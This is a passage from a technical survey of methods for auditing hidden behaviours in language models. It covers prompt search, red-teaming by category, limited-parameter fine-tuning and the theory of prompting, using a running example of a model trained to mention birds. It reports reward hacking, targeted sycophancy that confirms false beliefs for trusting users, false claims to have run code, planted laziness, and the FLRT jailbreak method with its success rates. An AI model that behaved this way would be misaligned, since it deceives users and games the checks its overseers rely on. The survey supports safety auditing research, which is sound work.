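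Tools also affect which hypotheses an agent considers. Petri generates conversations from a list of starting instructions, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified a concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. In half of the runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it used its own questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own.

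Evidence doesn't always lead to the right hypothesis either. For the model that becomes peppier, Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy. An auditor of the bird model might likewise see three mentions of herons and conclude that the model is fond of lakes.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Their main results also come from a single original model, which has quirks of its own. An agent may therefore find a real problem that nobody planted and get no credit for it.

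### WeirdChat: searching for many behaviours

An auditor can also prepare descriptions of many possible behaviours and search for all of them. Chowdhury and colleagues took this approach for WeirdChat, a catalogue released in July 2026. It contains more than 175,000 annotated transcripts from six open-weight models, grouped into over 1,300 patterns. Each pattern is a cluster of similar prompts, so the same behaviour may appear in several patterns.

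The audit used a white-box search that evolved prompts towards a chosen behaviour and a black-box search that generated and tested large numbers of prompts. Both needed a rubric for the judge. Here the rubric was a series of yes-or-no questions, which Gemma 4 31B answered.

The search also revealed faults in the rubrics. An early rubric for harmful advice counted a suggestion to apply ice to the skin as harmful. In each round of revision, the search ran with the draft rubric and a person labelled the transcripts it found. Where the judge disagreed with the person, a language-model agent rewrote the rubric. This continued until the judge and the person agreed consistently. Labelling these transcripts is more useful than labelling random responses, because the search concentrates on cases that the rubric gets wrong.

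One entry shows how hard it can be to think of the right hypothesis. A user writes to DeepSeek-V4-Flash in English about an overcrowded lifeboat that will sink unless one person goes overboard, asking for a utilitarian analysis and a comparison with virtue ethics. The model replies in Russian, although the prompt contains no Russian and doesn't ask for it. Chowdhury and colleagues have no good explanation yet.

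This behaviour is easy to detect, since a simple program can compare the languages of a prompt and its response. The hard part is thinking to run this check and finding a prompt that triggers the switch to Russian. The auditor could then vary that prompt by changing the dilemma, removing the tags that divide the prompt into a scenario and a task, or asking only about virtue ethics. If one of these changes makes the Russian disappear, the auditor has a first clue to the cause.

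The rates that Chowdhury and colleagues estimated by resampling apply only to the prompts in the catalogue. They don't measure how often users encounter the behaviour, which also depends on how often people write such prompts. WeirdChat also covers only behaviours that a single user message can elicit, so it would probably miss a model that becomes peppier over several turns.

### Searching over kinds of query

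*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for categories of query instead of individual prompts. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in English. The query asks about dogs." If many different queries in a category elicit a behaviour, users are likely to encounter it without using any particular wording. Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 100,000 belongs to a category and 30% of the responses in that category show the behaviour. Ten million queries would then produce about 30 cases.

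The researchers built a data set of 1.4 million public user queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe ten attributes of each. They used these data to train one model to write plausible categories and another to write realistic queries for a given category. A third model scores how badly a response violates a principle, such as that the assistant shouldn't claim a human life history.

A fourth model, the filter, scores how innocent each query looks, to rule out queries that ask for the violation. If that score falls below the searcher's threshold, the query gets the lowest possible violation score, however bad the response is. The PAIR search for birds penalises direct requests for the same reason, but it reduces the score gradually instead of applying a cutoff.

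Rahn and colleagues tested two ways of searching. The first trains the category writer with reinforcement learning. For each category, the method samples 16 queries and bases the reward on the worst violation. They found that this produced categories with higher average scores than rewarding the average did. The model that writes the queries stays fixed, so the queries remain realistic.

The second method keeps the five highest-scoring queries and asks a strong language model what they have in common. For the bird model, the answer might be "The query mentions the morning. The query is about travel. The query is polite." The method then tries new queries with only some of these attributes. If queries that mention the morning still produce birds when they are neither about travel nor polite, they replace the others in the top five, and the next description mentions only the morning. The method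 also tries random categories in each round so that the search doesn't depend entirely on its first finds.

Each search could make up to 102,400 queries to the target model. The baseline had the same limit but tried random categories, which resembles simulating a deployment. For the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the best random category on Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9, compared with 11.7 for reinforcement learning and 10.9 for the second method. The scores have no natural unit and are comparable only within a principle. Both methods beat the baseline in every setting tested. The second method needed fewer queries to find good categories, which would matter to an auditor who can make only a few.

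The unfiltered score used in this comparison also gave credit for queries that invited the violation, and the model that guided the search also graded the results. The more surprising examples come from filtered searches. When users asked Claude Sonnet 4 for an essay about the Spring Festival, it wrote as if remembering a childhood in China. Llama was far more likely to make claims of AI dominance when a request for a timeline of future technology was in Chinese and asked for a list. An auditor who varied only one of topic, language and format could miss this combination.

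In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Rahn and colleagues suspect that such combinations arise because developers train models on separate data sets, from which the models learn accidental associations. The paper includes a black-box search tool, SURF, which takes a description of a failure and searches for combinations of prompt attributes that produce it.

Category search reduces guessing but doesn't remove it. The auditor still needs a principle to score against, and scoring against a principle about not claiming human experiences wouldn't reveal a habit involving birds. Category search may also miss a trigger as narrow as "on a clear morning", because few queries in a category about mornings would contain that exact phrase.

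### What a search without successes rules out

Suppose an auditor has thought of the bird hypothesis and draws 920,000 prompts independently from a fixed collection of user traffic. The bird model answers each one once, and no response mentions a bird. If $r$ is the rate of the behaviour across this traffic, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{920{,}000}$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{920{,}000} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-6}.$$

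The upper 95% confidence limit is about 3.3 per million responses, because a higher rate would have produced at least one bird more than 95% of the time. At that limit, a service that sends 100 million responses a day would still produce about 330 daily cases.

The limit applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled. If $Q(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$, and $r_m(x)$ is the rate at which that prompt produces birds, then

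$$r = \sum_x Q(x)\,r_m(x).$$

This average can be tiny even if $r_m(x)$ is 1 for some prompts. Suppose "on a clear morning" appears in one of every ten million prompts and always produces a bird. An audit of 920,000 prompts then has a 91% chance of finding nothing. A company that puts the same model in a weather app might see the phrase every day.

The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every bird. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to about 6.5 per million. The draws must be independent too. An auditor who takes 920 responses to each of 1,000 prompts has 920,000 responses, but only 1,000 independent prompts. The trigger could be in about 0.3% of the traffic and still have a 5% chance of being absent from all 1,000 prompts.

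*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) aims to predict deployment risks before a model is released. It acknowledges that its forecasts can be sensitive to the evaluation set, so they still depend on the distribution sampled.

GCG, PAIR and EvoPrompt use earlier results to choose later prompts. Because these prompts are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, an auditor can't apply the limit of 3.3 per million to user traffic or to prompts in general. Suppose a judge gives partial credit for mentioning any animal, and an evolving population of prompts settles on the topic of farms. After 920,000 responses without a bird, the auditor has learned a lot about farm prompts but still knows almost nothing about how the model responds to questions about the weather.

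Given the count, the prompts that the search tried probably had an average rate of no more than about 3.3 per million. But another run would try different prompts, and we can't infer their rate from this average.

An empty adaptive search is informative if the auditor knows how often the same search finds a behaviour that is present. Let $h$ be the auditor's initial probability that the model has a hidden behaviour of the kind in question, and $s$ the share of such behaviours that the search finds. If the search raises no false alarms, the probability after an empty search is

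$$\frac{h(1-s)}{h(1-s) + (1-h)}.$$

AuditBench provides possible values for $s$. If the initial probability is 20%, an empty search lowers it to about 14% for an audit that finds 35.5% of behaviours, and to about 9.5% for one that finds 58.0%. The average success rate on AuditBench's most difficult group of models was 22.2%. For models that hard, an empty search lowers the probability only to about 16%.

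Repeating the audit helps less than the formula implies if every run misses the same behaviours. The plain-chat agent rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic staff, so ten more runs of that agent would add little evidence that a model lacks this behaviour, and using a different tool would add more.

A weak search can also produce misleading comparisons between models. In the *BLOOM-WILT* experiments, adding optimisation to the standard auditor overturned the earlier safety rankings of four models. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own audits. It tailored many scenarios to the models it was testing during development, so a lower rate on another model may partly reflect a failure to find the right version of the scenario for that model.

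BLOOM-WILT's write-up adds that a scenario the auditor model can't imagine goes unaudited. More computation for the same auditor won't necessarily solve this.

**Lower bounds on propensity.** Transluce's propensity bound, introduced in 2025, can guide a search that hasn't produced any successes. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the reward used in training, for a response $y$ drawn from the proposal model $q$:

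$$\hat{R}(x,y) = \lambda S(x,y) - \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_m(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $S$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ is its weight. Suppose the proposal model is the bird model with an added instruction to mention a bird, and it ends a packing list with a remark about a heron. As invented numbers, let $\lambda S$ be 10 and the response's log-probability under the proposal model be −20. Without the instruction, the response's log-probability after "What should I pack?" is −38. This is 18 lower, so the reward is 10 − 18 = −8. After "I leave early tomorrow. What should I pack?", it is −29, which is only 9 lower, so the reward is 10 − 9 = 1. The second prompt is more promising, although ordinary sampling might not have produced a mention of a bird from either prompt.

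A combined version also samples a response directly from the target model and uses whichever response gives the higher value. The proposal model helps while successes are rare, and direct samples become more useful once the search has found effective prompts.

According to 3Blue1Brown, Transluce used the bound to train agents that found previously unknown behaviours in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. A low value is much weaker evidence than a high one, because the method gives only a lower bound. For example, if the trained habit is to put a robin in the first sentence but the proposal model always puts a heron at the end, the bound may stay low even for a prompt that reliably produces robins.

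The bound also applies only to a specific prompt. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains that these techniques find situations that might elicit a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests estimating that likelihood by measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulations of users.

### Looking for a behaviour by training a few parameters

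Limited-parameter fine-tuning, which Kane and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids the prompt search. The auditor trains the model briefly on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how readily it learns them. The idea is that a model which already has the behaviour in some contexts needs only a small change to show it everywhere, whereas a model without the behaviour has to learn it from scratch.

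The training uses LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights fixed.

1. Collect a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. Choose a random share $p$ of the adapter's parameters and train only those, typically for 100 steps.
3. Test the model on new prompts and have a judge score how strongly it shows the behaviour.
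4. Repeat with other values of $p$, including 100%.
5. Do the same with a control model, or with examples of behaviours that the target model is not believed to have.

If $e_p$ is the judge's score after training the share $p$, the *recovered elicitability* is

$$R_p = \frac{e_p}{e_{100\%}}.$$

A value of 0.64 means that the limited training produced 64% of the score reached by training the whole adapter, not that 64% of responses show the behaviour. Dividing by the full score accounts for some behaviours being harder to learn than others.

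If the auditor trains every parameter, the model learns the behaviour whether or not it was there before, but if the auditor trains too small a share of the parameters, the model learns nothing in either case.

**Model organisms.** Kane and colleagues first used the five Qwen3-8B models whose bad behaviour depends on a system prompt saying that nobody reviews the responses. Ten attacks had failed to separate these models from their controls. Five of them put words into the start of the model's response, and the other five asked it to play a character other than an assistant. The researchers collected 100 responses to each attack from each model.

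They then trained the organisms and controls on 450 examples of the relevant behaviour, with no mention of review in the system prompt. With 5% of the parameters, all five organisms showed their behaviour more strongly than their controls. The gap was largest at 3–10% for most behaviours, and at 10–50% for laziness, which meant completing only part of a list.

A control model may not exist in a real audit, so the researchers also trained each organism on all five sets of examples. With 5% of the full training, four of the five organisms learned their own behaviour almost as well as with all of it, but did not come that close on the other behaviours, and the lazy model did not learn even its own.

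**Other models.** The table summarises the main comparisons. The last column gives the share of adapter parameters at which the models or behaviours separated.

| Target model and behaviour | Compared with | Share trained |
|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3-8B organisms, each with its planted behaviour | Matching control models | Mostly 3–10% |
| Seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, each with a related behaviour | The original Qwen3-14B | Clearest at 10–20% |
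| Gemma3-27b-it, apparent distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 15–25% |
| Gemma3-27b-it, apparent distress | Replies in Greek and constant references to birds | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, false claims to have run code | Angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs | 5% |

The AuditBench test comes closest to a case where the auditor has only a rough idea of the behaviour. For the model that defends inanimate objects, for example, the researchers used examples of an assistant defending objects while helping with recycling. Training still separated all seven models from the original Qwen3-14B. However, the researchers chose these seven partly because their planted behaviours were clearly visible before any further training, so the test favours the method.

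Nobody is known to have planted the behaviours in the last three rows. Gemma tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. Training 5% of its parameters was enough to make it express distress immediately, and about as strongly as full training did. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. Mentioning birds was the control here, because the researchers had no reason to think that Gemma had a hidden tendency to do it.

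The researchers compared their method with the WeirdChat searches on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Those searches had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. The researchers' own test prompts revealed none of the three behaviours before training. At 5%, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two. The training results therefore matched those of a large prompt search without needing the prompts it had found.

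This agreement is encouraging, but the models' earlier training could also explain it. Developers often train chat models not to insult users or recommend drugs, which could make both behaviours harder to learn. A low score might then reflect resistance to the examples, not the absence of a hidden behaviour. The Gemma results make this explanation less likely, because replies in Greek and references to birds are harmless and Gemma still learned them more slowly. A stronger test would compare several harmless habits that are equally hard to learn for models without them.

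Kane and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, not as a reliable auditing tool. They haven't established how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The best share of parameters varies between tests, even for the same behaviour in Gemma, so an auditor has to try several values and needs controls to interpret the results.

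The auditor has to be able to fine-tune the model and, as with prompt search, needs a hypothesis, because each set of examples tests only one candidate behaviour. The AuditBench results show that the examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly, but it isn't known how close they have to be. Examples about birds might reveal a habit of mentioning herons but not a habit of mentioning lakes. The experiments tried few candidates per model, while a full audit would need to try many.

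It also doesn't identify the context in which the behaviour appears. If the bird model learned to mention birds unusually fast, the auditor would have reason to suspect a hidden habit but wouldn't know that the trigger was "on a clear morning". The result could still justify a larger query budget to search for the trigger.

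## Making the original model behave like the fine-tuned one

Once an auditor knows that the bird model mentions birds after "on a clear morning", they can also search for a prompt that makes the original model behave like the fine-tuned one, without changing its weights. The original model is now the target model. The prompt may ask for birds outright, so the harder part is deciding when the original model's behaviour is close enough to the fine-tuned model's.

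### What counts as a match

One similar answer is weak evidence that a prompt makes the original model behave like the fine-tuned one. If the prompted model adds a heron to a packing list, it may add one to every answer or never do so again. The prompted model is a *match* only if it shows the same behaviour as the fine-tuned model, at a similar rate and under the same conditions, on inputs that were not used to choose the prompt.

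The formal version compares probability distributions over responses. Let $p_f$ be the fine-tuned model, $p_o$ the original model, $s$ the added prompt and $Q$ the distribution of test inputs. The average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_f(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_f(y \mid x) - \log p_o(y \mid s, x)\big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the fine-tuned model from the prompted model is zero if the two models agree, and large if the prompted model assigns low probability to responses that the fine-tuned model often gives. A tester can estimate it by sampling responses from the fine-tuned model and computing the probability of each under both models. A simpler measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same set of responses.

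The next table classifies responses only by whether they include a bird. Half of the test questions contain "on a clear morning". The rates are invented.

| Model and added prompt | Birds with the phrase | Birds without it | Mean total variation | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no prompt | 95% | 1% | | |
| Original, no prompt | 1% | 1% | 0.47 | 2.09 |
| Original, "Always mention a bird" | 97% | 97% | 0.49 | 1.71 |
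| Original, "Mention a bird in about half of your answers" | 48% | 48% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Original, "Mention a bird if the user writes 'on a clear morning'" | 90% | 2% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The fine-tuned model mentions a bird in 48% of its responses overall, and so does the original model when prompted to mention one in about half of its answers. Measured by total variation, that prompt is still no better than no prompt, because it leaves out the condition under which the fine-tuned model mentions birds.

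The averages also depend on the mix of test questions. If the phrase appeared in only one question in 1,000, the original model would have a mean total variation of about 0.001 without a prompt and about 0.01 with the conditional instruction, so using no prompt would look ten times better than using the only prompt that works. A tester should report results separately for questions with and without the phrase.

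Phrases similar to the trigger also belong in the test set. In an earlier example, the bird model mentioned a bird in 14 of 20 responses to "on a bright morning". The original model would mention one in almost none if it were instructed to do so only for the exact trigger phrase, so an instruction about fine mornings in general might match the bird model better.

Sorting responses into two groups hides other differences. If the bird model always writes about herons and the prompted model about robins, they can write about birds equally often while the divergence over full responses is very large. The tester has to decide beforehand which differences matter.

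Searching for a longer prompt takes more examples. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed for a prompt's performance to carry over to new inputs. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of tokens in the prompt, ignoring smaller factors. By that standard, 20 questions are far too few for choosing a 200-token system prompt, and a good score on them may not hold on new ones.

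### A fine-tuned copy as the teacher

Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, used a fine-tuned copy of a chat model to guide a prompt search on the original model. Their aim was jailbreaking, so they trained the copy on 2,500 examples to comply with requests that the chat model declines. The copy is the teacher, and the original model with the added prompt is the student. In a harmless version, the student declines questions about birds and the teacher answers them. BLOOM-WILT's comparison included a version of the *FLRT* method.

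A fixed opening worked poorly on Llama-2 and Phi-3, which could produce it and then refuse anyway. The choice of opening words also mattered a great deal. For one request, Llama-3-8B assigned "Here" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ as the first word, and "Sure" about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A response written by the teacher is more likely to be one the student could also write.

The search for a prompt works as follows.

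1. The teacher answers the plain request, and the searcher keeps the first $K$ tokens of its response, $y_1, \dots, y_K$.
2. The searcher records the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each position in that response.
3. The student reads the same request with the added text $s$, followed by the same response, and gives its own probabilities at each position.
4. The searcher edits $s$ to bring the two sets of probabilities closer.

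The loss for the last step is a cross-entropy,

$$L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{v} p_f(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \, \log p_o(v \mid s, x, y_{<i}),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<i}$ is the response before position $i$. It differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on $s$. If the teacher gives "heron" 60% and "duck" 30% at some point, the student does best by giving both words those probabilities, whereas GCG's usual loss rewards only the one in the target string.

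A second version compares internal activations. With $h^{20}$ for a model's activations at layer 20, the loss is

$$L_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big\| h_o^{20}(s, x, y_{<i}) - h_f^{20}(x, y_{<i}) \big\|^2 .$$

For this version, Thompson and Sklar fine-tuned the teacher only up to layer 4. The later layers are then identical in both models, so a close match at layer 20 should largely carry through to the output.

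The full objective still forces the first few tokens of the response. It also penalises repeated tokens and text to which several language models assign low probability. The search can insert and delete tokens as well as swap them, and a language model proposes the new tokens.

On Llama-2-7B, the method succeeded on 96% of 520 requests, compared with a published 56% for GCG. It reached 93% on Llama-3-8B, 95% on Phi-3-mini and 99% on Vicuna-7B. The comparison with GCG doesn't isolate the teacher's contribution, because the optimiser and the prompt length changed too, and earlier papers judged success in various ways.

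These rates count any compliance as a success, even if the student's wording is completely different from the teacher's. Most of the prompts were optimised for a single request, so they were never tested on held-out inputs, except for one long prompt that Thompson and Sklar optimised on ten requests and three models together. It succeeded on 88% to 90% of new requests to those models, but on only 3% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 12% to 15% of requests to versions of GPT-4.

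### Prompts that spell out what training rewards

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a flaw in its reward, which is called reward hacking. The exploit is then stored in the weights, where nobody can read it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used the same flawed rewards to optimise a system prompt instead. Their optimiser was GEPA, one of the evolutionary methods that Shamsi and colleagues turned into attacks.

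1. Start with a simple system prompt for the model that performs the task.
2. Run that model on many training examples and compute the reward for each response.
3. Show the examples, responses and rewards to a second model, which writes a better system prompt.
4. Repeat, keeping the prompts that earn the most.

In GEPA, the model that writes new prompts is given the responses and their rewards, unlike in EvoPrompt, so it can infer what leads to a high reward and write that into the prompt.

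The researchers built three settings, each with a reward that a model could exploit.

| Setting | Task | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint where there is one, and answering correctly otherwise |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Replies to simulated users with false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users whose stored "memories" show that they trust AI uncritically |
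| Word Chain | Linking words through familiar phrases, then criticising the result | Claiming that every link is sound, because the grader reads the self-criticism |

For each setting, they compared optimised prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning that hacked at similar rates. They checked whether the prompt described the exploit and whether the trained model's written reasoning mentioned it. A "significant majority" of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit. The trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently in all three settings.

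The contrast was clearest for sycophancy. One optimised prompt told the model to search the user's memories for signs of scepticism or blind trust, then to debunk the idea for sceptics and confirm it for believers. The trained models only sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't believe what they were telling the user, and they very rarely mentioned treating users differently based on how trusting they were.

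The researchers deliberately chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them. Hacking in coding tasks takes planning, so the model's reasoning usually reveals it, and prompts might have less of an advantage there.

GEPA makes fewer, larger changes than reinforcement learning, and it can miss strategies that training finds. Biddulph and Carroll therefore supplied GEPA with transcripts from a model already trained on the same task. This improved the prompts, even when the transcripts left out the trained model's reasoning.

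An auditor could use the same arrangement for the bird model. The writing model would see pairs of answers to the same question, one from the bird model and one from the prompted original, along with a reward based on their similarity. If the pairs showed that the bird model's extra remarks followed mentions of fine mornings, the writing model could state that condition in the next prompt.

In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. The search may also have missed better prompts. *Reflection in the Dark*, by Liu, Xia and colleagues, reports that GEPA lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 23.81% to 13.50% when it started from a defective prompt. A shortfall after one GEPA run is therefore weak evidence that no prompt could do better. A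 reader commenting on Biddulph and Carroll's write-up suggests repeating the search with different random seeds to see whether the prompts converge.

To establish that the original model matches the fine-tuned one, a tester would have to compare their behaviour on each kind of input, because equal reward wouldn't be enough. Two models can earn the same reward while hacking on different questions, or while hacking at different rates if the one that hacks less gives better ordinary answers.

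Because the exploit is in plain English, the researchers could have a language model delete the unwanted instructions and keep the rest. In general, the flawed reward then fell, the quality they wanted rose, and hacking became less common.

In a few cases, though, some hacking remained after the deletion. One leftover line in the sycophancy setting recommended jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience. The line doesn't mention agreeing with anyone, so a reader could easily overlook it.

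A prompt also needn't describe anything the original model already does, so it may cover only part of the fine-tuned model's behaviour. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism even before optimisation, so the optimised prompt didn't need to mention this. Similarly, if the original model already added birds to answers about gardening, a prompt could copy the bird model perfectly without any reference to gardens.

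### A prompt that brings out more than it mentions

The same prompt can have different effects on two models that behave alike without it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such pairs by training models on documents about fictitious characters. One character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. Each character's training set mixed 1,000 documents, such as encyclopaedia entries and news articles, with about the same amount of ordinary web text.

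After this training, the models still never or almost never showed either of their character's two behaviours. The researchers then wrote system prompts that told the model to show one behaviour and mentioned nothing related to the other. They used three prompts for each character and sampled 100 responses to each prompt. The table gives the average share of responses that showed the unmentioned behaviour.

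| Character | Behaviour in the prompt | Unmentioned behaviour | After the documents | Without the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 56% | 0% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 47% | 0% |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | 45% | 0% |

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. When the researchers trained the models on question-and-answer pairs that showed only the first behaviour, the second appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning produced only the first behaviour. Training on a related behaviour instead, such as preferring cats or eagles to owls, produced the second in at most 10% of responses.

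So a prompt can reproduce a side effect of fine-tuning as well as its intended result, provided that the model has already learned the link. The result of an audit can therefore depend on which original model the auditor prompts. Suppose a developer trains a model on the Acaciawl documents and later fine-tunes it to prefer owls. An auditor who prompts the version from just before the owl training would often get the acacias too. With the version from before the documents, the auditor would get only owls, and might wrongly conclude that the owl training had introduced the acacias.

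The experiment also means that an auditor can't infer all of a prompt's effects from reading it. A GEPA prompt about owls could look complete and harmless but bring out a second behaviour that appears nowhere in its text. The auditor would notice this only by testing the prompted model on unrelated questions.

These couplings were artificial and strong. The documents described the two behaviours as belonging together and made up about half of the training text. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether realistic pretraining data create similar couplings, but they did find that couplings can form indirectly. When one set of documents connected owls to acacias and another connected acacias to the city of Gumi, fine-tuning on owls made the model name Gumi as its favourite city every time, although no document linked owls to Gumi.

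### How far prompting can go in theory

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, analyse the gap between fine-tuning and prompting in terms of reward. In their set-up, a second model, the *prompter*, rewrites each request before the original model sees it. Let $J_f$ be the average reward of an ideally fine-tuned model, $J_o$ that of the original model, and $J_{o,\rho}$ that of the original model with prompter $\rho$. Then

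$$J_f - J_{o,\rho} = (J_f - J_o) + (J_o - J_{o,\rho}).$$

The first bracket is the reward that fine-tuning gains over the original model, and no prompter can change it. The second bracket is negative if the prompter helps, so a good enough prompter can cancel the first. If the reward is 0.90 for the fine-tuned model, 0.50 for the original model and 0.85 for the original model with the prompter, then fine-tuning gains 0.40, the prompter recovers 0.35, and the remaining gap is 0.05.

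They also prove a bound for the best prompter, $\rho^*$, under a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from a starting prompter $\rho_0$:

$$J_f - J_{o,\rho^*} \leq r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(p_f(\cdot \mid x),\, p_o(\cdot \mid x))\big] + r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(p_o(\cdot \mid x),\, p_o(\cdot \mid x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_0)\big].$$

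Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, TV is the total variation distance, and $x'$ is the starting prompter's version of request $x$. The first term measures how far fine-tuning moves the model's responses. The second measures how much the starting prompter's rewriting changes them, and the third reduces the bound according to how far the best prompter is from the starting one.

This is an upper bound on the gap, so prompting may still work when the bound is large. In the bird example, where the maximum reward is 1 and the reward depends only on whether a bird appears, the first term is 0.47, but the conditional instruction leaves a difference in reward of at most 0.03. A small bound would be more useful because it would guarantee that a good prompter exists.

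In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) use the structure of transformers, the networks behind most language models, to derive a more specific limit on what a prefix can do to attention. A prefix is a set of trained vectors placed ahead of the input at every layer. Most prefixes correspond to no text, but every text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a text prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't.

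In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of information from the positions it can see. Let $t_i$ be the result at position $i$ without a prefix. If a prefix vector $s$ attracts a share $a_i$ of the attention, the new result is

$$t_i' = a_i W_V s + (1 - a_i)\, t_i,$$

where the matrix $W_V$ is part of the model's fixed weights. The prefix adds something in a constant direction and scales down the rest.

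Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to "clear", 30% to "morning" and 10% to "train". A prefix that takes half of the attention reduces these shares to 30%, 15% and 5%, so their ratio is still six to three to one. No prefix can change that ratio, but fine-tuning can change the weights that determine it.

Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer only to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order by making it attend to the largest numbers first. A prefix couldn't teach it this, because the model still attended to the smallest numbers first. Prefixes could select a task that a model had already learned, and could combine known skills to perform some similar new tasks. The number of trainable parameters wasn't the obstacle, since fine-tuning the same number could be enough to learn the new task.

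The formula applies to one layer with fixed inputs. In a deep model, the prefix's effect on the first layer changes what the second layer receives, so relative attention can shift in later layers. For large models, the result is therefore better read as a reason to expect difficulty with new skills than as proof that a particular behaviour is out of reach. For example, any model that follows instructions can easily mention a bird under a stated condition.

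Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* by treating a prompt as evidence. In their account, a model trained on many tasks behaves like a Bayesian predictor, which assigns each task a probability and updates these probabilities as it processes the prompt. The right prompt can raise the probability of a familiar task to nearly one. But evidence can't raise a probability from zero, and they conclude that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

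**How much a text prompt can specify.** The number of possible prompts also limits what prompting can reproduce. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model arbitrary one-token answers to 1,000 questions, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are $32{,}000^{1{,}000}$ possible sets of answers but only $32{,}000^{20}$ prompts of 20 tokens, and each prompt can produce at most one set under greedy decoding. Covering every set would take prompts of at least 1,000 tokens. One sentence is enough for the bird habit because the habit follows a simple rule.

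Yu and colleagues prove a related result for sampled responses. For some sets of questions, no model with fixed weights can reach a given loss on every possible set of answers if prompt length grows only polynomially with answer length. Longer prompts don't fully solve this, because they also find that with very long prompts the model is likely to give the same answer to all questions of the same length.

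They also show that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Typical searches may be easier, but this worst-case result is another reason not to treat a failed search as proof that no prompt exists.

The counting limit does not apply to soft prompts, which are trained vectors used in place of input tokens, because a vector can take infinitely many values. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a suitable soft prompt can make a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate any function in a broad class. Such a layer has learned nothing, so everything specific to the task must come from the prompt. Shin and colleagues argue that success under a prompt gives a lower bound on what a model already knows. This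 argument is therefore much safer for a short text prompt than for a soft one. If an auditor can reproduce the bird model's behaviour only with a long soft prompt, the vectors may contain much of what the fine-tuning taught.

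## What a found prompt shows about the model's internal behaviour

A prompt can make the original model match the bird model on every test question without showing how either model produces the birds. The table lists four claims a tester might make about a found prompt, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it asserts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Output | This prompt produces this response. | Sample fresh responses. |
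| Tendency | The model tends to respond this way to ordinary inputs. | Paraphrase the prompt and sample ordinary inputs. |
| Training | Fine-tuning put the tendency there. | Search a control model with equal effort. |
| Route | The prompt works inside the model in the same way as the trained trigger, or through the weights that fine-tuning changed. | Compare activations, then intervene on them. |

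The claims can't be ordered so that each implies the next. For example, a garbled string might elicit the behaviour through the same internal mechanism as the trigger, even though no user would ever type it.

### Testing the output, the tendency and the training

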